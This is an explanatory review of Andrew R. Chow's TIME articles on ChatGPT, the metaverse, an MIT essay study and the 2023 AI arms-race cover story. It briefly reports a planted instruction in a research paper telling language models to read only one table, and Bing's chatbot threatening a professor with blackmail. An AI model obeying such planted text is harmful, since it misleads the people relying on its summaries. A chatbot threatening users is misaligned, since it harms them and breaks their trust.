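# Andrew R. Chow's TIME reporting on ChatGPT and the generative AI boom

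## Chow's move from crypto and the metaverse to ChatGPT

Andrew R. Chow is a technology correspondent at TIME magazine. In early 2023 he wrote a series of articles about ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and the surge of investment and products that followed. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which is AI that produces new text, images, code, sound or video in response to a request. Chow wrote for general readers, many of whom had never used such a program, so it mattered which sources he consulted and trusted.

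Chow's earliest pieces for TIME, from 2017 to 2019, were about the Grammys, the Oscars, Solange and *Game of Thrones*. His publisher, Simon & Schuster, lists earlier work for *The New York Times*, Pitchfork and NBC News. He later turned to cryptocurrency, and in 2022 he wrote a TIME cover story on Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, a few months before crypto prices crashed. Simon & Schuster calls the profile "prescient". His first book, *Cryptomania* (2024), is about the crypto boom and the fall of the exchange FTX. TIME's author page, *Andrew R. Chow*, now gives his beat as "crypto, AI, tech regulation, and culture".

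He also wrote for a TIME newsletter called *Into the Metaverse*. The metaverse was the technology industry's name for shared 3D virtual worlds where people would work, play and shop as animated figures, often using a headset. By the end of 2022, both crypto and the metaverse were in trouble. FTX had gone bankrupt that November, and The Ringer (2023), looking back a year later, called the metaverse "a bust" and described an industry that badly needed its next big thing. ChatGPT came out within weeks of the bankruptcy.

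### The articles, and which of them are Chow's

The earliest article on ChatGPT under Chow's name that has come to light is *Why the AI Explosion Has Huge Implications for the Metaverse* (2023), from about eight weeks after the launch. The main dates since then are these:

- 27 January 2023: the metaverse article.
- February 2023: articles on ChatGPT's growth to an estimated 100 million monthly users and on people who fall in love with chatbots, and a cover story, with his colleague Billy Perrigo, on the contest among technology companies to release AI products first.
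- August 2025: TIME ran his short profiles of people in or around AI, among them David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on the subject, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son took his own life after an obsession with a chatbot.
- September and October 2025: the AI company Anthropic's wishes in Washington, ByteDance's video generators and, with Perrigo, OpenAI's video app Sora.
- 4 February 2026: a housing crisis in Abilene, Texas, where construction of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, had begun.
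- 19 February 2026: "The People vs. AI", a cover story.
- March to June 2026: TIME ran his reports on a lawsuit that blames Google's Gemini chatbot for a suicide, on layoffs at Oracle, on the electoral strength of data-centre opponents and on injuries among workers at Stargate.

TIME's *The People vs. AI* (2026), which Chow wrote with Harry Booth, profiles nine Americans who want to stop AI or slow it down. It opens with a protest in Richmond, Virginia, against data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models. The article cites an estimate from the research group Data Center Watch that activists stalled $98 billion of data centre projects in the second quarter of 2025, and discloses that TIME has a licensing agreement with OpenAI. Their colleague Shah (2026) reported in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* that the opposition has grown since.

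Perrigo, a correspondent in TIME's London bureau, covered the launch of ChatGPT for the magazine. He put questions to the chatbot on 2 December 2022, two days after its release, and TIME (2022) printed the whole exchange. On 18 January 2023 he published an investigation into the Kenyan workers who had helped to make ChatGPT less offensive. Around three dozen employees of the outsourcing firm Sama had read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could build a program to detect such material. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama disputed the figures and put the workers' pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. Perrigo had payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers, much more evidence than most reporting on AI had at the time. Columbia Journalism Review credits him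 with doing much to expose this kind of labour. Chow drew on both of Perrigo's pieces nine days after the investigation appeared.

### What ChatGPT was, and why it made things up

At release, ChatGPT was a web page with a text box. It could hold a conversation, draft a letter, write a rap or computer code, and summarise a subject. It could not search the internet or generate images.

ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict which word is likely to come next. To write an answer, the program predicts one piece of text, adds it to what is already there and predicts again. Kanjun Qiu, who ran the start-up Generally Intelligent, described it to Perrigo in TIME as "a statistical model." ChatGPT's model came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

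A model that only continues text converses awkwardly. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI therefore added a second round of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Popular Science's *OpenAI's new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* explains that human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the AI, with suggestions from the model to help them. The model learned to imitate these conversations. Next, OpenAI took messages that the chatbot had written to trainers, generated several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them from best to worst. It used the rankings to train another program, the reward model, to predict the score a trainer would give any reply. An algorithm then gradually adjusted the chatbot towards replies with higher scores.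 OpenAI repeated the process several times.

No step in this training checks statements against the facts. The first round favours likely text and the second favours text that a person ranked highly, so a well-written wrong answer can do well in both. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and said this was hard to fix partly because the second round had no "source of truth". People in the field call such errors hallucinations. Three days before Chow's article, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) reported one expert's estimate that they occurred 15% to 20% of the time, and gave the example of a claim that nine women can make a baby in one month. The estimate is rough because the rate depends heavily on what people ask.

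In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) have since traced the errors to two sources. The first is that some facts follow no pattern, such as an obscure person's date of birth. Nothing in the surrounding language distinguishes the right date from 364 wrong ones, so a model that has learned only what dates look like will guess. The second is how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy on such a test. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to penalize confident errors.

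It is unclear how far that would go. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. It also reviews evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which gives the second round of training its own bias, and more encouraging work in which larger models gave reasonably accurate estimates of their own chance of being right on multiple-choice questions. Error rates can still fall a long way, even if they never reach zero. Most of this research appeared after Chow's article, but OpenAI's warning was already public, and that warning is directly relevant to the first people he interviewed.

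### The metaverse article

Chow begins by asking readers to imagine describing their dream house in a paragraph, perhaps a home by a placid lake or a metal dome on a fiery planet with alien butlers, and then walking into it with their friends. He writes that AI has brought that future close, and that people in the metaverse business think AI could rescue their project.

They argued that a virtual world needs huge quantities of landscapes, buildings, furniture and inhabitants, which are slow to make by hand. The ordinary internet filled up because anyone can write a sentence or take a photograph, but almost nobody can casually make a 3D object. Rev Lebaredian, the Nvidia vice-president in charge of Omniverse, the chipmaker's 3D simulation software, told Chow that a 3D internet would need its users to create content too, and that "the only hope we have" of this was help from AI. This is a sensible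 explanation of why virtual worlds were hard to fill, but a less convincing one of why people stayed away from them. Lebaredian assumed that better and more plentiful scenery would bring the public in, and Chow spoke to nobody who had tried the metaverse and left.

The article offered weaker evidence of what AI tools could already do than its summary suggested. In its summary line, TIME described the tools as "already proving indispensable" in building virtual worlds, but Chow writes in the text that the use of AI in making them "isn't quite there yet" and that ChatGPT's role so far is mundane. He also lists three new "text-to-3D generators" from the autumn of 2022, at least one of them wrongly. Meta's Make-a-Video turned text into short video clips, not 3D objects. Nvidia's GET3D did make 3D shapes, but it learned to do so from pictures, and text prompts were a secondary feature. Only Google's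 DreamFusion clearly fits the description. Within days, NYU School of Professional Studies (2023) repeated the list, crediting TIME, in a metaverse bulletin that also reported layoffs in the sector.

Chow emailed Sean Ellul, co-founder of the 3D design studio Metaverse Architects, to ask whether ChatGPT had affected his work. Ellul replied with five tidy paragraphs about how he used it, including a disclosure in the fourth that ChatGPT had written the email. In a single prompt, he had asked the program to explain to "Andrew, from TIME" that the company used ChatGPT to brainstorm code, prepare articles, think up projects and write emails like this one. He had barely edited the result.

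Chow found the email "staid, yet completely believable and informative", and took it as proof of ChatGPT's basic powers. It did show that the program could write a business email, but "informative" is harder to accept. ChatGPT had no information about how Metaverse Architects worked beyond the few facts in Ellul's request. The rest of the five paragraphs came either from Ellul's light editing or from what such emails usually contain. Chow had asked a source a factual question and received, in part, plausible filler. He treats this as a charming surprise, which it was, but it was also a small demonstration of the weakness OpenAI had warned about.

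Ellul's daily use of ChatGPT raises the same worry. He used it to adjust design ideas, find marketing techniques and create architectural blueprints. The blueprints are puzzling, because ChatGPT then produced only text, and the floor plan that illustrates the article came from Midjourney, an image generator. When asked how often he used ChatGPT, Ellul asked Chow how often he searched on Google. But a search engine returns pages whose origin the reader can inspect, while ChatGPT in January 2023 could not show where its information came from, as Axios had pointed out that week. This matters little for brainstorming, where a bad idea can be quickly rejected, but it matters a lot for finding things out, and the article does not clearly distinguish the two uses.

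The creative work holds up better. Ellul blended nine human faces in Midjourney to make a near-photographic portrait of a young woman, then asked ChatGPT for the life story of a 24-year-old from a tiny fantasy village who works at an inn. Within seconds, ChatGPT produced Elspeth, a former farmhand and blacksmith's apprentice who had always felt that something was missing. Chow calls the result "fairly generic, but not a bad starting point", which is about right. He also makes clear that Elspeth was still only a picture and a paragraph. Animating her in three dimensions would have required tools that were not yet available to the public. Nvidia researchers had announced Magic3D in November 2022, but it needed 40 minutes to produce one object, such as a blue poison-dart frog on a water lily.

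Lebaredian said that progress in AI comes in lulls and explosions, but he was "fairly certain" that within ten years most people would be making good 3D scenes and objects, like the lake house, "just by talking to the computer". He expected it much sooner. Nvidia sells the chips that such systems run on, so he had good reason to sound confident. Ellul's studio sold virtual worlds. Chow names both men's jobs but doesn't mention that all the enthusiasm in the article comes from people who build or sell the tools.

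Lebaredian may well still turn out to be right. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that generates a scene from a text description as the user moves through it, though it kept a world consistent for only a few minutes and had trouble with several independent characters in one place. In November 2025, World Labs, a start-up co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released Marble, which turns text, photographs or video into a 3D scene that the user can edit and download. By early 2026, seven years before Lebaredian's deadline, someone willing to look for the right tool could describe a house by a lake and wander around it, although bringing all their friends was harder. Even a tool that most people could use would still fall short of what the metaverse companies needed, which was a virtual world that most people visit.

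Under the heading "Danger signs", Chow describes the risks of a place where nobody can tell people from machines. Impostors could deceive visitors more easily, and users might take bad advice from AI characters or become emotionally dependent on them. Ellul agreed that the risks were serious. He expected deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, to reach "a whole other level", because anyone could now "create identities on the fly". Chow also lists biased and toxic output, and Perrigo's findings from Kenya. The list is good for its date, and most of it is Chow's own. He interviewed no independent researcher, and he ends with Ellul's hope that education would keep people from either stifling the technology or indulging it.

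Chow also quotes ChatGPT's statement, from Perrigo's interview, that programs like it are "just tools" that people should not rely on for critical decisions. In the full exchange in TIME, Perrigo first asked whether there were safety issues if people took such programs to be conscious, and ChatGPT answered that there were none. It gave the cautious reply that Chow used only after Perrigo quoted a research paper on the danger of misplaced trust. These opposite answers, a few lines apart, support Perrigo's warning to readers not to take ChatGPT's responses as factually accurate, and they make even its criticism of itself unreliable evidence.

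The warning about false identities has held up, even outside virtual worlds. In June 2026 TIME published Chow's report on scammers who used AI to impersonate a rock band, Sons of Legion, and cheat its fans.

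## ChatGPT's record growth and how far people trust its answers

Twelve days after the metaverse article, TIME published Chow's *How ChatGPT Managed to Grow Faster Than TikTok or Instagram* (2023), which tried to explain the chatbot's rapid growth. He reported that 100 million people used ChatGPT at least once in January 2023, two months after its launch. TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million monthly users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

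Chow begins by noting that OpenAI let anyone try ChatGPT for free, while Google and other companies held back similar programs because their output was unpredictable and could do harm. ChatGPT was also easy to use. People typed into a plain text box, as they would on Google, and could adjust their request if they disliked the answer. Many came for the novelty. One person wanted a Bible-style verse on how to get a peanut butter sandwich out of a video recorder, and a request for fantasy weapons inspired by Elvis produced a "Love Me Tender Dagger". Soon they were using it for job applications, academic papers and computer code. Demand exceeded what OpenAI's computers could handle, and many visitors saw only a message that ChatGPT was at capacity.

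These reasons are all plausible, though Chow has little evidence for how much each one mattered. He supports the point about use at work with traffic data showing that programming was among the main uses. He also returns to Sean Ellul, the metaverse designer, whose email had called ChatGPT a "game-changer for our productivity and creativity". Chow labels the email "ChatGPT-assisted", but he had reported earlier that ChatGPT wrote nearly all of it.

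### Where the 100 million came from

The figure came from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not from OpenAI. They published it in a research note on 1 February 2023, using data from Similarweb, which estimates how many people visit websites. Bove (2023) reported for Fortune in *The A.I. revolution is here* that the comparison with TikTok and Instagram came from the same note. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT May Be the Fastest Growing App in History* (2023) gave more of the numbers: about 57 million monthly users in December, and around 13 million visitors a day by the end of January. Gizmodo asked UBS for the original analysis and got no reply.

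The research group AI Impacts also looked for the source of the figure. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, its researcher found that the press reports all seemed to lead back to Similarweb, but could not find a detailed report behind them. The researcher provisionally accepted the figure but mentioned claims that it had been inferred from total site visits and might be too high. Chow names Similarweb and UBS as the sources but doesn't say the figure was an estimate.

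Chow was more careful about the record. He quoted the UBS analysts' sentence, "we cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app", and his headline says only that ChatGPT grew faster than TikTok and Instagram, which is still true if the estimate is roughly right. Gizmodo turned the analysts' sentence into a claim that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history. AI Impacts found that the 2016 mobile game Pokémon GO had grown substantially faster, even after allowing for the smaller number of people online at the time. The game had months of publicity before its release, whereas the researcher found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch. In July 2023, Meta's text app Threads passed 100 million sign-ups in five days, though that comparison is looser because Instagram users could join with their existing accounts and a sign-up is not the same as a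 monthly user.

A monthly count includes everyone who tried ChatGPT once out of curiosity. Even if 13 million people had visited on every day of January, the average user would have used it on only about four days. Moon (2026), of the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that ChatGPT took a year to pass 100 million weekly users. The monthly and weekly figures can both be correct, but the weekly one is better evidence of regular use.

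ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of whom pay, according to the latest OpenAI figures, which the Chinese news site DoNews (2026) reported on 3 December 2026, citing Bloomberg. Growth had slowed before then. OpenAI had hoped to reach its first billion by the end of 2025, Palazzolo and Woo reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. OpenAI's research acknowledges that a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). The number of people is therefore somewhat lower, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

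### No breakthrough, but a risk of misplaced trust

Chow writes that experts were split over whether ChatGPT marked a new era or whether the hype would fade as people hit the chatbot's limits, but he doesn't name anyone on either side. The two experts he cites say the technology was not very new. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called ChatGPT "not particularly innovative" and said it relied largely on the Transformer, a neural network design that Google unveiled in 2017. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Chow that most people in the field were surprised by ChatGPT's popularity because it involved no fundamental breakthrough.

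LeCun worked for a competitor and had some reason to be unimpressed, but Mitchell agreed with him, and they were right about the core of the program. Their point was a useful correction for readers who had just learned that ChatGPT was growing faster than TikTok. But it had little bearing on whether the growth would last, because people used ChatGPT for what it could do for them, and few cared how old its design was.

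Chow explains how ChatGPT works in one misleading sentence. He says it answers questions "by running the Internet's vast amounts of data through powerful neural networks", which he describes as software loosely modelled on the neurons of the brain. That is a fair summary of how ChatGPT was trained, but not of how it answered questions. A reader could easily think that it looked things up, which it could not do.

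Mitchell worried most that people would use ChatGPT in place of a search engine. As an example of its errors, Chow cites a detailed history it wrote of a "successful civilization" created by the dinosaurs. "People are much more likely to accept what something says when it's automated," Mitchell told him. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

Presumably nobody believed the dinosaur history. Mitchell's warning was about readers, and the dangerous errors are the ones they can't spot. Chow had no evidence of how often ChatGPT misled people, and there can't have been much ten weeks after the launch. Some has appeared since. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes an MIT experiment in which researchers followed 67 people for four weeks and quizzed them on whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. AI assistants looked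 useful for detecting fakes, but relying on them too much could weaken people's own ability to detect them. This problem is slower than the one Mitchell described, and it can arise even when the chatbot's answers are good.

She was also concerned about people asking ChatGPT for mental health guidance, as some Reddit users already did. She said it could give toxic or bad advice without being able to recognize it as bad. She expected regulation to come only after "something horrible happening". Her job was to look for harm, and her warnings take up much of the article's last third. The metaverse piece relied instead on people selling the tools.

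Schools acted without waiting for regulators. Chow reports that districts around the United States, including New York City, had already banned ChatGPT to stop students from using it to write their homework. He calls this "a predictable backlash" and gives it one sentence. The bans addressed cheating but not how the chatbot would affect students who used it with permission, a question Chow returned to two years later.

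### The MIT essay study

On 17 June 2025 TIME published Chow's *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills, According to a New MIT Study*. A team led by Nataliya Kosmyna, a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab, had posted the 206-page study online a week earlier without waiting for peer review.

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, studied 54 people aged 18 to 39 from five Boston-area universities. They assigned 18 to write with ChatGPT as their only source, 18 to use websites but no AI, and 18 to use no tools. In each of three sessions over four months, participants chose one of three essay questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, such as whether people should always think before they speak. They had 20 minutes to answer it.

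The participants wrote while wearing an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, whose 32 electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly activity at one electrode seemed to influence activity at another. Compared with the group that wrote without tools, total connectivity was roughly 34% to 48% lower in the search group, depending on brain-wave frequency, and up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group.

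After each session an interviewer asked the writers to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. The number in each group who failed to do so correctly was as follows:

| Group (18 people each) | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| Web search | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| No tools | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first column shows the most striking result in the paper, and the sample is large enough to support it. But the gap nearly closed in the second session, when everyone knew the question was coming. People who used ChatGPT could mostly remember a sentence once they had a reason to, so their earlier difficulty seems to reflect inattention more than a loss of ability.

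The researchers then invited everyone to an optional fourth session, and 18 people came. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and nine who had worked unaided now used it, each on a topic they had written about before. Seven of the nine former ChatGPT users could not quote from their essays. Their connectivity was also lower than the unaided group's had been in its second and third sessions, which Kosmyna and colleagues took as a sign of "cognitive debt", a long-term cost of repeatedly leaving mental effort to a machine. A simpler explanation is that these nine may just have had less practice, since this was their first time writing unaided in the experiment and their connectivity was higher than the unaided group's had been on its first attempt.

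Chow reported that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that its sample was "relatively small". He also reported its more hopeful result, that connectivity rose when people who had first written alone then used ChatGPT, so it may matter whether students write alone first. He noted that several people had posted chatbot summaries of the paper. Kosmyna had expected this and planted an instruction in the paper telling language models to read only one table.

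In other places he goes further than the evidence. His headline is about critical thinking, which the experiment didn't test. He writes that "the subjects" rewrote an earlier essay, without mentioning that only 18 of the 54 returned. He also repeats a claim from the paper's conclusion that the unaided writers were more satisfied with their work. This conflicts with the paper's interviews, in which 17 of the 18 ChatGPT users were satisfied after the first session, compared with 15 of those who wrote alone.

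The article's strongest language is about children, but the study had no participants under 18. "Developing brains are at the highest risk," Kosmyna told Chow. She said she had released the paper early because she feared some policymaker would propose "GPT kindergarten". The only outside expert Chow quotes is Zishan Khan, a psychiatrist who sees many young patients who rely on AI for schoolwork and expects their memory and resilience to weaken. Khan gives a clinician's impression and does not comment on the experiment, so a neuroscientist would have been a better choice.

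Other coverage was much worse. The team had published an FAQ for the press by 21 June, when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted from it. In it, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" to the question of whether language models make people dumber, and ask journalists to avoid words such as "brain rot", "damage" and "harm". Chow opens his article by asking whether ChatGPT harms critical thinking, though he may well have written it before the team made this request. The team evidently didn't mind, because the study's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, lists TIME among the outlets that avoided sensational claims. The researchers also toned down their own claims. In their paper they wrote of "a likely decrease in learning skills", but on the website they say only that possible changes need exploring, and they call all the conclusions preliminary.

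Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, complained that people were "massively" misreading the paper as proof that AI hurts the brain. The Marketing AI Institute quoted him as saying it was unsurprising that students told to write with a chatbot's help engaged less with their essays. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025), which appeared eight days after Chow's article, did consult a neuroscientist. Adam Green of Georgetown University shared the worry about overuse but noted that the last session had only 18 people, and suggested that returning to an old topic might draw on different mental resources from starting a new one. Kosmyna said in the same article that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can mean deeper engagement but also inefficient thinking or overload.

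The most detailed criticism came in January 2026, in a formal comment on the paper by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026). They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They were also unsure how the team had handled its many statistical tests. Thirty-two electrodes make 992 directed pairs, and the team ran up to 1,000 tests on them. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of those would look significant by chance alone, so the results depend heavily on how the team corrected for this, which the paper does not make clear. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT users even had more significant connections than the people writing alone. Stanković and colleagues also point out that the search group remembered its essays as well as the unaided group did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that memory gets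 worse the more people depend on a tool.

The MIT paper was still a preprint in September 2026, when *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on handing mental work to AI, cited it alongside a far larger analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. In that analysis, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI can do for them after ChatGPT's release, and showed a lasting drop in what they remembered on later supervised tests. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits with generative AI, found that neither seniority nor experience with the tools reliably made them more responsible users.

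## The 2023 cover story on the AI arms race

TIME published its cover story on the AI boom online on 16 February 2023, eight days after Chow's article on ChatGPT's growth. Chow and Perrigo (2023), in *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*, argue that technology companies are rushing AI to the public much as social media companies once chased growth, and that similar harms will follow. By "arms race" they mean the contest to release AI products first. The phrase was already in use. In Fortune, Gordon (2023) had quoted an analyst who used it for the rivalry between the United States and China, and Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race* had applied it to Microsoft's relaunched search engine.

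Chow and Perrigo told subscribers in an email that TIME's editor-in-chief had asked for the piece only the week before. They drew on their experience of earlier booms, crypto for Chow and social media for Perrigo, and concluded that "you should be concerned at least as much as you're excited".

The print cover showed an exchange with ChatGPT about the headline. ChatGPT called it "thought-provoking" and "attention-grabbing", but added that some might find it "sensational or alarmist", according to 80 Level's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Featured on TIME Magazine's Cover*. ChatGPT would probably have given a similarly balanced answer about most headlines, so the exchange is a neat demonstration of the product, but readers learn little about the article from it.

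### How the race began

The labs that held back their generative tools had reason to be careful. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day it was posting racist abuse. When OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it admitted users gradually from a waiting list.

That August a London start-up, Stability AI, released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run. In Chow and Perrigo's account, this ended the restraint. ChatGPT followed three months later. Microsoft then announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, as Simons also reported for TIME in *Keeping AI in Check* (2023). On 7 February 2023 Microsoft unveiled a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. "A race starts today," said its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

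Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, including wrong figures from a clothing retailer's accounts, but nobody pointed them out for almost a week. Investors punished the error that people noticed, which gave companies only a weak incentive to check their facts.

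OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E about five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. That timing fits the article's account, although it doesn't prove that Stable Diffusion caused what came next. With ChatGPT, the pressure seems to have come from other rivals. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that OpenAI hurried the chatbot out because its executives feared another company would release one first. That still supports the article's main point that competition overcame caution.

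### The lesson from social media

The article's most important comparison is with social media. Facebook and its competitors built enormous audiences, then made money by showing them ads. The longer people stayed, the more the companies earned, so they designed their products to hold attention. By the time the harms were obvious, the business depended on the features that caused them. Chow and Perrigo think AI companies are making the same mistake of putting growth before safety. They expect trouble from advertising, AI search, the power of a few large companies and perhaps eventually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

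They were right that advertising would come to chatbots. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort", but in February 2026 the company began testing ads in ChatGPT for some American users. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes. The greater danger is that a chatbot might steer people towards a sponsor's product while appearing to give neutral advice. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened, but social media's worst problems also took years to appear.

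The worry about search was that a chatbot would answer the question itself, leaving people with no reason to visit the websites that supplied the information. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when the page had an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Some of the gap may be due to the kinds of question that trigger a summary, so Pew's comparison can't show exactly how many visits publishers have lost, but it strongly supports what Chow and Perrigo expected.

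The comparison with social networks has limits. People stay on a social network partly because their friends are there, but they can change chatbots in a minute. Downloadable models have also given customers an alternative to the largest American companies. On the other hand, a social network mostly passes on what its users write, while a chatbot writes the text itself, so its maker has more control over the text and more responsibility for it.

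### Checking four of the figures

The article says that AI could add more than $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, citing the accounting and consulting firm PwC. PwC made this forecast in June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, and it covered AI of every kind, although in the article it looks like a forecast about ChatGPT and similar tools. Chainey (2017), writing for the World Economic Forum, reported the forecast as meaning that the world economy would be 14% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. PwC also had a commercial interest, and a later technical report (PwC, 2018) described the forecast as making "a clear and compelling case for AI investment and development". Crowdfund Insider's *AI Adoption May Boost Global GDP by 15 Percentage Points by 2035* reports PwC's newer estimate, which is for a gain of about the same size but five years later.

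Chow and Perrigo also write that nearly half the AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied, a response rate of 17%. In one question, it asked them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered, 48% gave the worst option at least 10%.

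That is close to what the article says, but the median answer was only 5%, which sounds much less alarming. "Extremely bad" might also cover disasters short of extinction, so AI Impacts asked some respondents directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The medians were 5% and 10%, depending on the wording, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* concluded that people had not simply been exaggerating lesser disasters. Because so few people replied, the respondents could have been the most worried researchers. However, AI Impacts got similar results in 2023 from about four times as many people. The bigger weakness is that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects over many decades.

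The third figure is about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, estimated for TIME that 80 to 120 people in the world worked on it full time. A month earlier, Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, had estimated that about 400 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI, around 300 of them in technical research. The technical group is roughly three times Conjecture's number, probably in large part because Hilton included engineers and other staff. The article contrasts Conjecture's figure with the thousands of engineers making AI more powerful. That contrast would hold with either estimate and probably still holds, although McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counts about 600 technical workers and 500 others.

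Finally, the article says that AI's "computational power" doubles every six to ten months. The range matches a 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which found that the computation used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and about every ten months for the very largest models. Much of this growth came from developers spending more money, and a model trained with twice the computation is not twice as capable. The figure is therefore weak support for the article's claim that AI was improving at a "breakneck pace", although the claim was correct.

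### Two defences of moving fast

Some developers thought early release was safer. They argued that ordinary users find problems a company's own testers miss, and that people adapt better if they encounter AI while it is still fairly weak. The article mentions this view only briefly.

The new Bing provided some support for the case for early release. Microsoft began with a limited group of users, and within days the chatbot had declared its love for one journalist and threatened a philosophy professor with blackmail. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. But a company can make this kind of repair only when it runs the program on its own computers. Stability AI could not recall Stable Diffusion from the people who had downloaded it. Early release also works best against harms that show up quickly, and social media showed that some harms take longer to appear.

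Nadella defended Microsoft's pace in a May 2023 interview with another TIME journalist. By then, the company had put at least $13 billion into OpenAI. *Microsoft's CEO Responds to Concerns About AI* (Semuels, 2023) reported that he believed AI could bring back the productivity growth of the mid-20th century, spread it more evenly, and help people without much formal education become programmers. He said that Microsoft kept humans in charge by design, because its Copilot assistant would not send an email without a person's input.

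Nadella took the dangers of AI seriously, at least in public. The day after the Bing launch, he told CBS that runaway AI, "if it happens, is a real problem", Fortune (2023) reported. But most of what he told Semuels is an argument for having AI, without explaining why it is needed quickly. In the full interview in TIME, Semuels asks whether developers should be "a little bit more cautious" with something they created. Nadella answers that it isn't the time to stop, though she hadn't suggested stopping. When she asks who decided that AI was so urgent, he talks about slow economic growth and doesn't mention competition with Google, although he had announced a race three months earlier.

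### Whether it is an arms race at all

Katja Grace, who ran the 2022 survey, objected to the arms race metaphor. She had already argued at length for restraint in December 2022, and on 31 May 2023 TIME published her short essay "AI Is Not an Arms Race". In an ordinary arms race, two countries spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a country that stops will lose. Grace argued that AI may be different because the winner could be the AI itself, in which case hurrying would be a bad move even for a purely selfish company.

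A simple example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that two labs are competing. Finishing first is worth 10 points to a lab, finishing second is worth 5, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Careful work is safe but slower. Each rushed project has its own chance of causing a disaster, and if both labs move at the same speed, either is equally likely to finish first. One lab can then expect these average scores:

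| Chance of disaster from each rushed project | Both careful | It rushes alone | Only its rival rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

At 10%, the labs are in a true arms race, because each does better by rushing whatever its rival does, even though both would gain if both were careful. At 40%, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so rushing is a mistake. The labs may also disagree about the odds. Grace compares them to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person starts running because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than someone else would.

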